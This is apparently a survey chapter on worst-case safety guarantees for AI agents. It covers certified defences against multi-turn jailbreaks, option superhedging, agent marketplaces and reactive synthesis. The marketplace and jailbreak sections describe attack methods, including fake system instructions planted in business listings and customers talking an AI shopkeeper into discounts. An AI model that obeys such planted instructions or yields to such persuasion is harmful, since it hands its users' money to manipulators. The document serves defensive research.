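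Sampling can support a claim about every adversary if a further argument connects the sampled messages to all the others. Randomised smoothing provides such an argument. The defence scrambles each incoming message at random before the model reads it, so two messages that differ by a few characters often produce the same scrambled text. This limits how differently the system can treat them, so measurements on one message yield a bound for all messages that differ from it only slightly. Liu and colleagues call part of their procedure randomised smoothing, but they describe it as certifying the fraction of altered messages that receive a safe reply, which is again an average.

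Liu and colleagues also show that persistence can follow from limits on how far one turn can move the conversation's state, without sampling messages. They report that this result gives β = 0 in many practical settings, and they use the sampled estimate instead.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stated bounds on the share of safe conversations range from 28 to 55 per cent at five turns and from 8 to 32 per cent at ten. Under the stronger of two attacks, the measured share exceeded the bound by 18 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o, for instance, stayed safe in 78 per cent of five-turn trials, against a bound of 55 per cent.

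These gaps are expected if the bound is valid, but they could also appear if it is invalid, because the tested attacks may do less harm than the worst permitted attack. If the worst one left GPT-4o safe only 30 per cent of the time, the bound of 0.55 would be false, but a weaker attack could still leave it safe 78 per cent of the time. The stronger test attack followed prepared templates, and Liu and colleagues describe it as weaker than the adaptive attack it imitates.

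Real attacks also fall outside the edit bound, as the paper acknowledges, because they change what a message means and the formal claim covers only small changes to its characters. The customers who talked Anthropic's shopkeeper into discounts wrote their own messages. Even a flawless certificate with this bound would not protect an agent from persuasion, only from typing errors and minor tampering.

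*Lumos* (2025) makes a more modest claim, which sampling can support. The designer specifies a distribution of three-turn conversations, draws 1,000 of them and has a judge mark each response as safe or unsafe. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate on conversations from that distribution. If all 1,000 were safe, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.4 per cent. In one version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last one, but the rule for choosing it is still fixed in advance, so the claim does not cover users who follow a different rule.

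Sampling methods for single questions face the same difficulty when researchers extend them to conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that its method would need a model of how a user responds to each intermediate output. A designer who uses such a model is again treating the user as a source of noise.

### Barrier functions for dialogue

Other researchers learn a barrier function from examples of safe and unsafe conversations instead of modelling the conversation as a game. NBF-LLM, by Hu, Robey and Liu, represents a conversation as a point in a vector space and learns a boundary around the safe region. A filter then checks whether the conversation is moving across that boundary.

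Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this filter against seven multi-turn attack methods while evaluating a defence of their own. The attacks used 120 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter reduced their average success rate from 74.9 to 50.6 per cent. The rate with the filter varied widely between methods, at 7.5 per cent for two of them and 86 to 87 per cent for two others.

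An opponent would choose the most effective method instead of spreading effort over all seven. NBF-LLM lowers the success rate of the most effective method only from 98.3 to 87.4 per cent. The defence that Miah and colleagues propose, in which the model reasons about where the conversation is heading before each reply, lowers it to 21.7 per cent, but has no barrier function and no proof. NBF-LLM also reduced the share of sensitive but harmless requests that received a full answer, from 93.0 to 87.5 per cent.

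*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions inside the language model. Its method, BarrierSteer, reads the model's hidden state, a list of numbers the model computes as it writes each word or part of a word. A learned barrier function *b* separates safe hidden states from unsafe ones. When the barrier condition fails, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the condition again.

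Tran and colleagues prove that, under local assumptions, this correction keeps the hidden state in the learned safe set or moves it back towards it. The proof's equations don't include the user. They assume that the controller can move the hidden state in any direction by any amount, so no opponent could overpower it. The user's influence comes through the text the model has read, and the proof relies on *b* classifying the resulting states correctly. The training labels for *b* are coarse because they mark every position in an unsafe response as unsafe, even a harmless opening phrase. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers and doesn't cover the worst case for the generated text.

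Their experiments show how much this matters. Nine attack methods supplied both training and test data, with different harmful requests in the two sets. A tenth, which optimises its attack against the defended model, appeared only in the test set. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine known methods, no defence | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | With BarrierSteer |
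|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The barrier works well on new requests when the attack method is familiar. Against an attacker that adapts to the defence, results range from excellent on Llama-2 to poor on Gemma, where they also vary widely between training runs. Testing only the nine known methods would have made Gemma look the safest of the four models.

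Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. With a correction setting 100 times as high, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2 in only 2.7 per cent of cases. However, the model also refused 77 per cent of harmless test prompts, up from 29 per cent, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7 to 37.8 per cent.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address a different weakness. An ordinary barrier function lets the generated text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, where a small modelling error can push it across. Their filter enforces a minimum distance from the threshold, and they prove that the text keeps this distance if it starts far enough away and certain conditions on the model and the classifier hold. So far they have tested the filter in simulations on a small transformer,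 the type of neural network used in current language models. The extra distance can compensate for a small error in the classifier's score, but it doesn't help when the classifier rates a harmful reply as clearly safe, and users can search for requests that produce such replies.

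## Markets as opponents

A market is easier to model as an opponent than a chatbot user is, because a market affects a trader mainly through a single number, the price, while a user can write almost anything. Mathematicians in finance have modelled markets as opponents since the 1990s, using a method they call superhedging. A trader who owes a payment that depends on a future price holds enough cash and stock to make the payment on every price path the model allows.

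The standard example is a call option, a contract that lets its owner buy a share on a set date at a set price called the strike. If the strike is $100 and the share is worth $130 on that date, the trader who sold the option owes $30. If the share is worth less than $100, the owner lets the option lapse and the trader owes nothing.

### One trade against one price move

Suppose the share costs $100 today, the strike is $100, and cash earns no interest. The trader starts with *c* dollars and buys Δ shares, borrowing if necessary. The opponent then moves the price up or down by at most 10 per cent, and the option expires. The failure set contains every outcome in which the trader has less than they owe on the option.

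At a price of $110 the trader owes $10 and has gained 10Δ on the shares, so *c* + 10Δ must be at least 10. At $90 the trader owes nothing but has lost 10Δ, so *c* − 10Δ must be at least 0. Adding the two conditions gives 2*c* ≥ 10. The guarantee therefore costs at least $5, and $5 is enough if the trader holds half a share. The same holding covers every price in between, because the trader's wealth changes linearly with the price and the amount owed never exceeds it.

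More generally, if the price can end anywhere between *d* and *u* times its starting value, the cost is

*c* = 100(*u* − 1)(1 − *d*)/(*u* − *d*)

and the trader holds (*u* − 1)/(*u* − *d*) shares. If the price can fall to zero, this simplifies to 100(*u* − 1)/*u*.

| Allowed final price | Cost of the guarantee | Shares held | Money borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 to $110 | $5 | 0.5 | $45 |
| $50 to $150 | $25 | 0.5 | $25 |
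| $0 to $200 | $50 | 0.5 | None |
| $0 to $1,000 | $90 | 0.9 | None |
| $0 to $10,000 | $99 | 0.99 | None |
| $0 upwards, no limit | $100 | 1 | None |

In the last row the certificate still exists, but it only tells the trader to buy the share and hand it over.

In this game, the trader chooses a position first, and the opponent sees it before choosing how the price changes. If the trader could see the price change first, the guarantee would be easy to meet, because the trader would buy before every rise and stay out before every fall.

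The opponent loses nothing, however, by announcing the probabilities of its moves in advance, as long as it keeps the actual move secret. Its best choice is to set the price at $90 or $110 with equal probability. If the price rose or fell on average, the trader could profit by taking a huge position, but with these probabilities no position gains or loses on average. The average payment on the option is then half of $10, or $5, the same as the cost of the guarantee. These probabilities describe the opponent's best play and are not a forecast of the price. *On robust pricing-hedging duality in continuous time* (2015) studies this link between the average payment and the cost of the guarantee for whole price paths, when the designer can also use the known prices of other options.

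A seller needs the $5 to be safe from loss, but the option's market price may be lower. Ferrando and Gonzalez (2014), in *Discrete, Non Probabilistic Market Models*, derive a range of reasonable prices from the allowed paths alone. Here the range is $0 to $5, because the share price might not move at all.

### Many trades within limits

The interval market model repeats this game. At each trading date, the opponent multiplies the price by any factor between two fixed limits. According to *Game theoretic analysis of incomplete markets* (2011), several researchers arrived at the idea separately, including Kolokoltsov, Bernhard, and the team of Roorda, Engwerda and Schumacher, which named it.

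The solution works backwards from the last date. Suppose there are two moves of up to 10 per cent each. If the price first rises to $110, it can then rise to $121, and the one-step calculation gives a cost of $10.50 at the $110 price. If the price first falls to $90, it can't get back above $99, so the trader needs nothing. The cost today is the average of the two, $5.25. With four moves the cost today is about $7.85, and with 100 it is about $38.

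The cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of moves. When an agent could not adjust its reserve, as in the 2,000-step example, the damage done by the opponent grew in proportion to time. A trader does better because the shares gain value whenever the debt grows.

Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1995), in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, let the trader and the market act continuously. The opponent chooses the volatility σ, which measures the typical size of price movements over a year, from a band between σ_min and σ_max. A designer can take the band from past prices or from the prices of traded options. If *V* is the cost of the guarantee at share price *S* and time *t*, then with zero interest

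∂*V*/∂*t* + ½*S*² · max over σ of [ σ² ∂²*V*/∂*S*² ] = 0

Avellaneda and colleagues call this the Black-Scholes-Barenblatt equation. It is related to the Isaacs equation, but the trader's choice does not appear in it because holding ∂*V*/∂*S* shares cancels the effect of small price moves in either direction. The opponent does the most harm by choosing σ_max where *V* curves upwards as a function of the price and σ_min where it curves downwards.

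The value of a single call is convex in the share price, so the worst case is the highest possible volatility. For a one-year call with the share and the strike both at $100, the guarantee costs $7.97 if the volatility is known to be 20 per cent and $11.92 if it could be as high as 30 per cent. A portfolio of different contracts often costs less to guarantee than the contracts would separately, because no single volatility is the worst for all of them. Avellaneda and Paras (1996) use this in *Managing the Volatility Risk of Portfolios of Derivative Securities* to choose which traded options a firm should buy to reduce its worst-case cost.

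### When volatility has no limit

Cvitanić, Pham and Touzi (1999), in *Super-replication in stochastic volatility models under portfolio constraints*, found that when volatility varies at random, the cheapest guarantee depends on whether volatility has an upper limit. If it has none, no strategy guarantees the payment for less than buying at the start and holding to the end, which for a call means buying the whole share. *Buy-and-Hold Property for Fully Incomplete Markets when Super-replicating Markovian Claims* (2017) proves this for a wider class of markets and payments.

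On a graph of the payment against the final price, the cost is the height, at today's price, of the lowest curve that stays on or above the payment and never bends upwards. For the call, the height of that curve equals the share price.

The same rule gives a much cheaper guarantee if the debt has a ceiling. Suppose the trader never owes more than $50. A third of a share, which costs $33.33, then covers the debt at every price. It is worth exactly $50 when the share price reaches $150, where the debt stops growing. A trader who has already sold the unlimited call can create this ceiling by buying a second call with a strike of $150. If that call costs $2, the whole guarantee costs $35.33 instead of $100, provided the seller of the second call pays what it owes.

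Other debts are impossible to guarantee. *Continuous-time trading and the emergence of probability* (2009) describes a contract that has no end date and pays the highest price a share ever reaches. If the share starts at $1, a trader can guarantee $1 on the day it first reaches $*x* by buying 1/*x* of a share for $1/*x* and selling it that day. The contract amounts to a small payment of this kind for every level above $1, and the sum of 1/*x* over all those levels is infinite, so no finite amount of starting money can guarantee it.

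Trading fees can also ruin a guarantee. *Super-replication under proportional transaction costs* (1999) finds that when each trade costs a fixed percentage, buying and holding is again the cheapest guarantee in continuous time. Constant small adjustments make the fees add up without limit. A trader who adjusts once a day pays finite fees but must treat the whole day's movement as one step, as the interval model does.

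### A limit on total fluctuation

A guarantee that assumes only a limit on each move can be very expensive over a long period. If a share can move 10 per cent on each of 250 trading days, a one-year guarantee on the call costs about $57. Real shares sometimes move 10 per cent in a day, but not every day.

Abernethy, Frongillo and Wibisono (2012), in *Minimax Option Pricing Meets Black-Scholes in the Limit*, developed an earlier game by DeMarzo, Kremer and Mansour. They limited the variance of each price move, given the past, and proved that the cost approaches the standard Black-Scholes price as trading becomes more frequent. The opponent's best play approaches geometric Brownian motion, the random process that Black and Scholes assumed. They ruled out large jumps and didn't provide a strategy for the trader.

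Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) solved both problems in *How to Hedge an Option Against an Adversary*. They gave the opponent a budget *c* for the whole game. The squared fractional price changes from all rounds can add up to at most *c*, and no single change can exceed a limit ζ. A budget of 0.04 allows 400 moves of 1 per cent or four moves of 10 per cent.

In each round, the trader invests *a* dollars in the share, the opponent picks *r*, and the trader gains *ar*. With *m* rounds left, the cost of the guarantee is

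*V*(*S*, *c*, *m*) = min over *a* of [ max over *r* of ( −*ar* + *V*(*S*(1 + *r*), *c* − *r*², *m* − 1) ) ]

The remaining budget *c* is part of the state. The minimum and maximum are swapped relative to the Isaacs equation because *V* is now a cost that the trader wants to keep low.

Let *U*(*S*, *c*) be the Black-Scholes price when the total variance still to come is *c*. Write *U*_S and *U*_c for its slopes in the price and in the budget, and *U*_SS for its curvature in the price. If the trader uses *U* as an estimate of the cost, one round changes that estimate, after counting the gain on the shares, by about

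*r*(*S* · *U*_S − *a*) + *r*²(½*S*² · *U*_SS − *U*_c)

Investing *a* = *S* · *U*_S removes the first part, whichever way the price moves. The second part is zero because *U* satisfies the Black-Scholes equation, ½*S*² · *U*_SS = *U*_c. A large move hurts the trader but also uses up the opponent's budget, and the two effects cancel. The leftover error is proportional to *r*³, and the sum of |*r*|³ over the whole game is at most ζ*c*. The cost therefore tends to *U* as the permitted jumps shrink towards zero.

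For a budget of 0.04, *U* is $7.97, the price at a known volatility of 20 per cent. Jumps raise the cost. With a budget of 0.01, many tiny moves cost the trader about $4, but one jump of 10 per cent uses the same budget and costs $5, as in the first example.

The general proof gives an explicit but extremely loose limit on the extra cost of jumps. For this call and a budget of 0.04, the limit is about $391 multiplied by the fourth root of ζ. To bring it below $1, the largest jump would have to be smaller than about four parts in 100 billion. With jumps of up to 6 per cent, the limit is nearly $200, while buying the share costs $100. A designer who needs a guarantee at realistic jump sizes should solve the game numerically, which is manageable because the state contains only the price, the budget and the number of rounds left.

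No rule keeps a market's total at or below 0.04. The trader has to get that figure from past prices, so it has the same weakness as the shop's record of 20 returns. If the true total is 0.09, a trader who set aside $7.97 can end up about $4 short.

Tests on past data can suggest whether a cautious strategy works better. *Non-concave stochastic optimal control in finite discrete time under model uncertainty* (2024) compared a robust hedge, built for a range of possible models, with the standard Black-Scholes hedge. In a first test period of 57 days, the robust hedge had a smaller average error (0.079 against 0.092), and its largest error was much smaller (0.37 against 0.60). In a second period of 59 days, its average error was nearly twice that of the Black-Scholes hedge (0.039 against 0.021).

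### When the agent moves the price

These results assume that the trader's own orders don't affect the price. Bernhard, Engwerda and colleagues derive the Black-Scholes theory as a game without probabilities and assume a perfect market with no trading costs or delays. Abernethy, Frongillo and Wibisono let the trader buy or sell arbitrarily large amounts.

An AI agent that makes large trades, or many agents that run the same model, would break this assumption in a harmful way. To hedge a call, the agent buys after a rise and sells after a fall, which pushes the price further in the same direction. Suppose that each rise of 1 per cent makes the agent buy enough to add another 0.2 per cent. That rise triggers more buying, for a total of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 per cent. All moves are then a quarter larger and their squares 56 per cent larger. A market that would have used a budget of 0.04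 uses 0.0625, and the guarantee costs $9.95 instead of $7.97. If the agent's buying added as much as the rise that triggered it, the sum would have no limit. A rival who knows about the hedge can also buy first, set off the agent's orders and sell to it at the higher price.

Most agents that shop or run a business can't hedge against their customers' behaviour, because no traded asset tracks it. But some of their promises are in effect options or similar contracts, such as the onion contract that a customer proposed to Anthropic's shopkeeper. The terms, which the AI manager drew up and Anthropic quotes, set a base price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260. If onions cost more in January, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would. At ten times the base price the shop would owe $2,340, and the contract set no maximum. If the market can move without limit,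 the certified hedge is to buy 400 pounds of onions at the start and keep them until January. The manager's terms left the buying to the customer, so the shop would have held nothing that gained value as its debt grew. A maximum payment would have limited the shop's loss without any forecast of onion prices.

### Sellers who study the agent

In the superhedging game, the opponent sees the trader's position but can influence the trader only through the price. A seller dealing with an AI agent can also send it messages, which affect what the agent believes and decides to do.

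Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI assistants buy from AI agents that represent restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews, warnings about rivals, or fake system instructions telling the assistant to choose them.

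Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the manipulation tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to several of them, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator. All the models chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never the third, so a business gained more from replying quickly than from making a better offer. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

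The manipulators followed fixed scripts, and neither side learned from earlier rounds. An adaptive seller would learn that fast replies win and would reply first with the worst offer the assistant still accepts. It would also keep looking for a tactic that works on Sonnet 4.5.

Later experiments let the sellers adapt. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a seller's AI saw how often AI buyers had chosen each of eight products over 200 trials, then rewrote its product's description to appeal to them, without inventing features. *Toolflation* (2026) let sellers adapt over many rounds in a market for software tools. The seller agents had neutral instructions that didn't suggest misleading anyone, but they still distorted the market. The buyers chose from the descriptions alone, so everything they knew about a tool came from its seller. A buyer's certificate needs evidence that sellers can't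 write themselves, such as a trial run of the tool.

A seller's good reputation is only limited evidence that it will keep behaving well. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) asks simulated sellers whether they would deliver poor quality at two moments, when the market has just opened and buyers can't see sellers' history, and in the final round before it closes. A bad reputation does a seller little or no harm at these moments, so a bound on its actions based on past conduct has the least support then.

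Pricing experiments show how adaptive opponents can exploit an algorithm despite its formal guarantee. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models set prices against standard learning algorithms, including Exp3, and earned more by taking advantage of the period when the algorithms were still learning. Exp3 has a worst-case guarantee that, whatever its rivals do, its average result will over time come close to that of the best single price it could have kept throughout. But the guarantee permits losses along the way, which a shop with a $1,000 floor may not survive.

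In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), households traded electricity with each other through AI agents. When every agent was a language model, the sellers learned how much buyers would have to pay elsewhere and gradually raised prices towards that level. This took prices above the Nash equilibrium, the outcome when each side responds optimally to the other, so a buyer who had budgeted for the equilibrium price would have run short. Budgeting for the price elsewhere would have been safe, because no seller in the market could charge more than that and still make a sale.

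### Losing without noticing

Agents can lose money even when nobody attacks them. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let AI agents trade the employees' belongings for a week with no human intervention. In the market whose deals counted, the agents agreed to 186 sales worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

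For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Participants didn't notice the gap and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to detect that an agent is losing to stronger ones. Anthropic didn't make this market especially adversarial, so the gap may be larger where sellers are trying to exploit it.

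*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes three weeks in which the newspaper's reporters tried to get the better of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that they had persuaded it to buy for marketing, according to an extract in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, while *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) put it at more than $1,000. The shop lost money because the reporters changed what it chose to do, not because prices moved against it. Superhedging does not cover this kind of loss, and neither did the proof for the shop with momentum.

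An AI manager can waste money even without hostile customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a café in Stockholm spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and took in $5,700. Some of the spending was for setting up the café, but the manager also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it had forgotten its earlier orders.

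A check outside the model can prevent many of these losses, even when the model is mistaken. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds that general-purpose models lack the discipline a seller needs, including never selling below cost. A few lines of ordinary software can enforce that rule. Software can also limit a buyer's spending, so that an agent with a $100 limit can lose at most $100, even if every seller is lying.

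Like the instruction to buy the whole share, a spending limit is sound but doesn't make the agent useful, because the agent can still spend the full $100 on worthless goods. To certify that the agent gets something for its money, the designer has to control the order of events. If a buyer pays only after the goods pass a test, a dishonest seller can waste its time but not take its money. Anthropic similarly gave its shopkeeper a tool for collecting payment before ordering an item. Two cautious agents can't both wait for the other to go first, so they need a third party to hold the money, and both certificates then depend on that third party.

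## Other software as an opponent

Two agents that each wait for the other to go first can wait for ever. Computer scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because programs that share a file or a processor have to take turns. Programs also move between discrete states in discrete steps, so their game takes place on a graph and doesn't need differential equations like those behind the shop's value function.

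*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) describes the usual set-up, in which two players move a pebble along the arrows of a graph. Each point of the graph is a state of the whole system, and each arrow is an action. One player is the program the designer wants to build, and the other is its environment, meaning everything the program doesn't control. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program that meets its specification against every environment the graph allows.

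The results can be very cautious. In Randour's example, a robot lawnmower can cut the grass quickly in sunshine, but the noise may wake a cat that attacks the mower and interrupts the job. The synthesised controller never mows fast, because the cat could attack every time.

### A file and a lock

Suppose an agent must write a file that another program also uses, and a lock is meant to keep them from writing at the same time. In each round the other program moves first. It can take the lock if no one holds it, or keep or release the lock if it has it. While the agent holds the lock, the other program can do nothing. The agent then sees the result and can wait, take a free lock, or write. If the agent writes while holding the lock, the file is complete and the game ends. The only failure is writing without the lock, which is assumed to corrupt the file.

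The designer uses backward induction to find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can succeed. If safety is the only requirement, the pruning procedure used for the shop removes nothing here, because the agent can always wait.

For completion, the set starts with only the state in which the file is complete. The designer then adds every state from which the agent can enter the set in one step, whatever the other program does. This adds the state in which the agent holds the lock, because the agent can write at once. It doesn't add the state in which the lock is free, because the other program can take the lock first, or the state in which the other program holds the lock, because that program can keep it. The next pass adds nothing, so the computation stops.

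| State at the start of a round | Can the agent avoid corruption? | Can it guarantee completion? | And if the other program always releases the lock eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the lock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock is free | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other program holds the lock | Yes | No | Yes |

The information order matters here too. Operating systems offer a single operation that tests a lock and takes it if it is free, so nothing can happen between the two. If an agent looks at the lock in one step and writes in the next, the other program can take the lock in between.

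### Assuming that the lock comes back

The last column of the table relies on a fairness assumption, which rules out refusing something for ever but sets no deadline. Suppose the other program releases the lock infinitely often. While it holds the lock, it can stay out of the agent's winning region only by never releasing it. The assumption forbids this, so the designer can add the state where the other program holds the lock to the winning region. The designer can then add the state where the lock is free, because the other program can only leave the lock to the agent or take it and release it later.

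In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann compute such assumptions automatically when a specification is too demanding. Their algorithm first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requires fairness for some of the remaining ones. For the lock, fairness for the release move is enough, so the designer doesn't have to forbid any moves.

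The assumption is weaker than an action bound but harder to monitor. If the contract sets a limit of ten rounds, the agent can detect a breach after the tenth, but no finite wait can show that a program will never release a lock. The assumption also gives the agent no deadline, so a payment file due on Friday needs an action bound.

The agent can wait forever for a lock even when the fairness assumption holds. If the agent checks the lock only every second round, the other program can keep releasing it and taking it back between checks. This satisfies fairness, because the lock is released infinitely often, but the agent never finds it free. A lock with a queue solves this by reserving the next turn for whoever asked first.

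### Meeting a contract by breaking the other side's half

A designer might write the agent's contract as "if the other program releases the lock infinitely often, the file gets written". The agent can satisfy this without writing the file if it takes the lock and never releases it. The other program can't release a lock it never gets, so the "if" part is false and the contract as a whole is true.

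Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises a win if none of the team's players gets injured, and then injures one. Existing synthesis tools do produce such strategies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, placed two robots in a maze of six cells. Each had to keep visiting two corners, and the walls forced both through the same middle passage. The task was to find a strategy for one robot, assuming the other would keep reaching its corners. A tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot parked permanently in the passage or in a corner the other needed. This made the assumption false, although the first robot never reached its own goals again.

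Majumdar and colleagues also require that, at every point in the game, the other side still has some way to fulfil its assumption. Their algorithm then finds the strategy a person would choose, in which the robots take turns in the passage. It uses four nested loops instead of the usual three, but its running time grows with the size of the graph at the same rate.

For the lock, rewording the contract is enough. It can assume that "whenever the other program holds the lock, it eventually releases it", which the agent cannot make false. If the agent never releases the lock itself, the assumption still holds, so the contract still requires the agent to finish the file.

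A contract of this form also doesn't specify what the agent should do once the other side has broken its half. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still be correct, because its obligation has lapsed. One remedy, called *k*-resilience, requires the system to keep its guarantees through up to *k* violations, as long as it then has enough time without violations to recover.

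When an agent shares a file with another program, the obvious precaution is a safety requirement that doesn't depend on the other program releasing its lock. The agent must never corrupt the file, whatever the other program does, and must finish its work on the file if the lock is released. If the other program never releases the lock, the agent waits and the file stays intact.

### Other programs with goals of their own

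Fairness restricts the other program's behaviour without explaining it. Several methods use the program's goal instead. If the program needs to read the agent's finished file, it cannot achieve its goal by keeping the lock forever, because the agent would never finish the file. If it only needs the lock to save its own data, it can save the data, keep the lock forever and still achieve its goal.

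*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) assumes that the other program never uses a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. If the program needs the agent's file, releasing the lock dominates keeping it for ever, so the agent can guarantee completion by waiting its turn. If the program only saves its own data, it succeeds whether or not it releases the lock, so keeping the lock isn't dominated. The agent can then guarantee no more against this indifferent program than against a hostile one.

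A designer who makes this assumption never loses a solution, as *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) notes, because it only rules opponents out.

Rational synthesis assumes that the other programs settle into an equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to the others. The optimistic version requires the agent to succeed in at least one equilibrium, while the cautious version requires success in every equilibrium. The program that only saves its data passes the optimistic version because there is an equilibrium in which it saves its data and releases the lock. It fails the cautious version because keeping the lock is also an equilibrium. A certificate based on the optimistic version therefore depends on the other program releasing the lock, which it has no incentive to do.

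Assume-guarantee synthesis looks for a set of strategies with which all the programs succeed together, and each succeeds whenever the others do. Brenguier and colleagues show its weakness with a scheduler that runs two tasks when a device driver requests them. The scheduler can fix one exact sequence of requests and permanently stop running tasks if the driver departs from it. This counts as a solution even though whoever wrote the driver had no way of knowing the sequence. Stopping the tasks makes the driver fail too, and the scheduler is only required to succeed when the driver does.

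By contrast, if every program has an assume-admissible winning strategy, each can choose one independently and any combination works. This is useful for agents from different companies, whose developers never meet. Each developer still needs to know the other agents' goals, which their companies may have reasons to keep private.

A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates, and it needs no assumption about the other program. If the other program holds the lock, an agent following such a strategy waits, takes the lock when it can and writes. The agent isn't guaranteed to finish, but it doesn't waste an opportunity to do so. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) pursues a similar aim with a hierarchy of levels, some of which apply when the system can no longer enforce its guarantees but could still meet them with help.

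| Assumption about the other program | What the agent can guarantee | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: it always releases the lock eventually | Completion, without a deadline | The agent may wait for ever |
| Assume-guarantee: it keeps to its part of an agreed set of strategies | Completion | The agent may legitimately stop cooperating |
| Assume-admissible: it avoids dominated strategies | Completion, if it needs the agent's file | A bug or an unknown goal can block completion |
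| Rational synthesis, optimistic: it settles in the chosen equilibrium | Completion | It may settle in another equilibrium and keep the lock |
| Rational synthesis, cautious: it settles in some equilibrium | Completion, if it needs the agent's file | A program that acts against its own interest can block completion |
| Best effort: none | No strategy dominates the agent's | Nothing can fail, but nobody has promised completion |

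In every row, the file is safe from corruption only if the designer made avoiding corruption a separate, unconditional requirement. This is true even of best effort. Suppose the goal is "finish by noon without corrupting the file". If the agent hasn't finished by noon, the goal has failed and every way of continuing counts as equally bad, so best effort permits the agent to corrupt the file.

### Limited memory and imprecise dice

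Programs often act at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. Suppose an agent must connect through one of two ports, and an opponent can block one port per round. The opponent can block a predictable agent forever. An agent that picks a port at random each round has an even chance of connecting each time, so it eventually connects with probability 1 and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still waiting after ten rounds.

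Other games need finer probabilities. Suppose the agent has to send one message, and the opponent can jam the channel in only one round. The agent fails if it sends in that round, and otherwise the channel is clear from then on. An agent that sends with probability one half in each round fails half the time against an opponent that jams at once. If it sends with probability 1 in 100, no opponent can make it fail more than 1 per cent of the time, but it needs about 100 rounds on average if the opponent never jams. An agent limited to probabilities that are multiples of 1 per cent can't get its failure rate any lower, even if it remembers the whole game, because the opponent can jam in the first round in which the agent might send.

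Chatterjee (2011), in *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games*, proves general results of this kind for winning with probability 1, or as close to 1 as desired. A controller with finite memory can do no better than one with no memory. If a controller with finitely precise probabilities can win with probability 1, it can do so by choosing uniformly among some of its moves. These limits apply only to the controller, and the opponent is unrestricted. This suits a certificate, because a designer knows the controller's memory but can only guess at an attacker's.

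### Tolerating a number of hostile programs

Distributed computing can treat faulty computers as worst-case opponents. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied computers that must agree on something although some of them may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different false messages to different recipients. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty.

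Later protocols for networks with unpredictable delays need the same threshold, even with signed messages. A computer can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty machines may never answer. Any two groups of *n* − *f* machines have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If all of these shared members could be faulty, they could send "pay" to one group and "don't pay" to the other. To ensure that at least one of them is working correctly, *n* − 2*f* must be larger than *f*, so *n* must be larger than 3*f*. Four is therefore the smallest number of computers that can tolerate one faulty machine.

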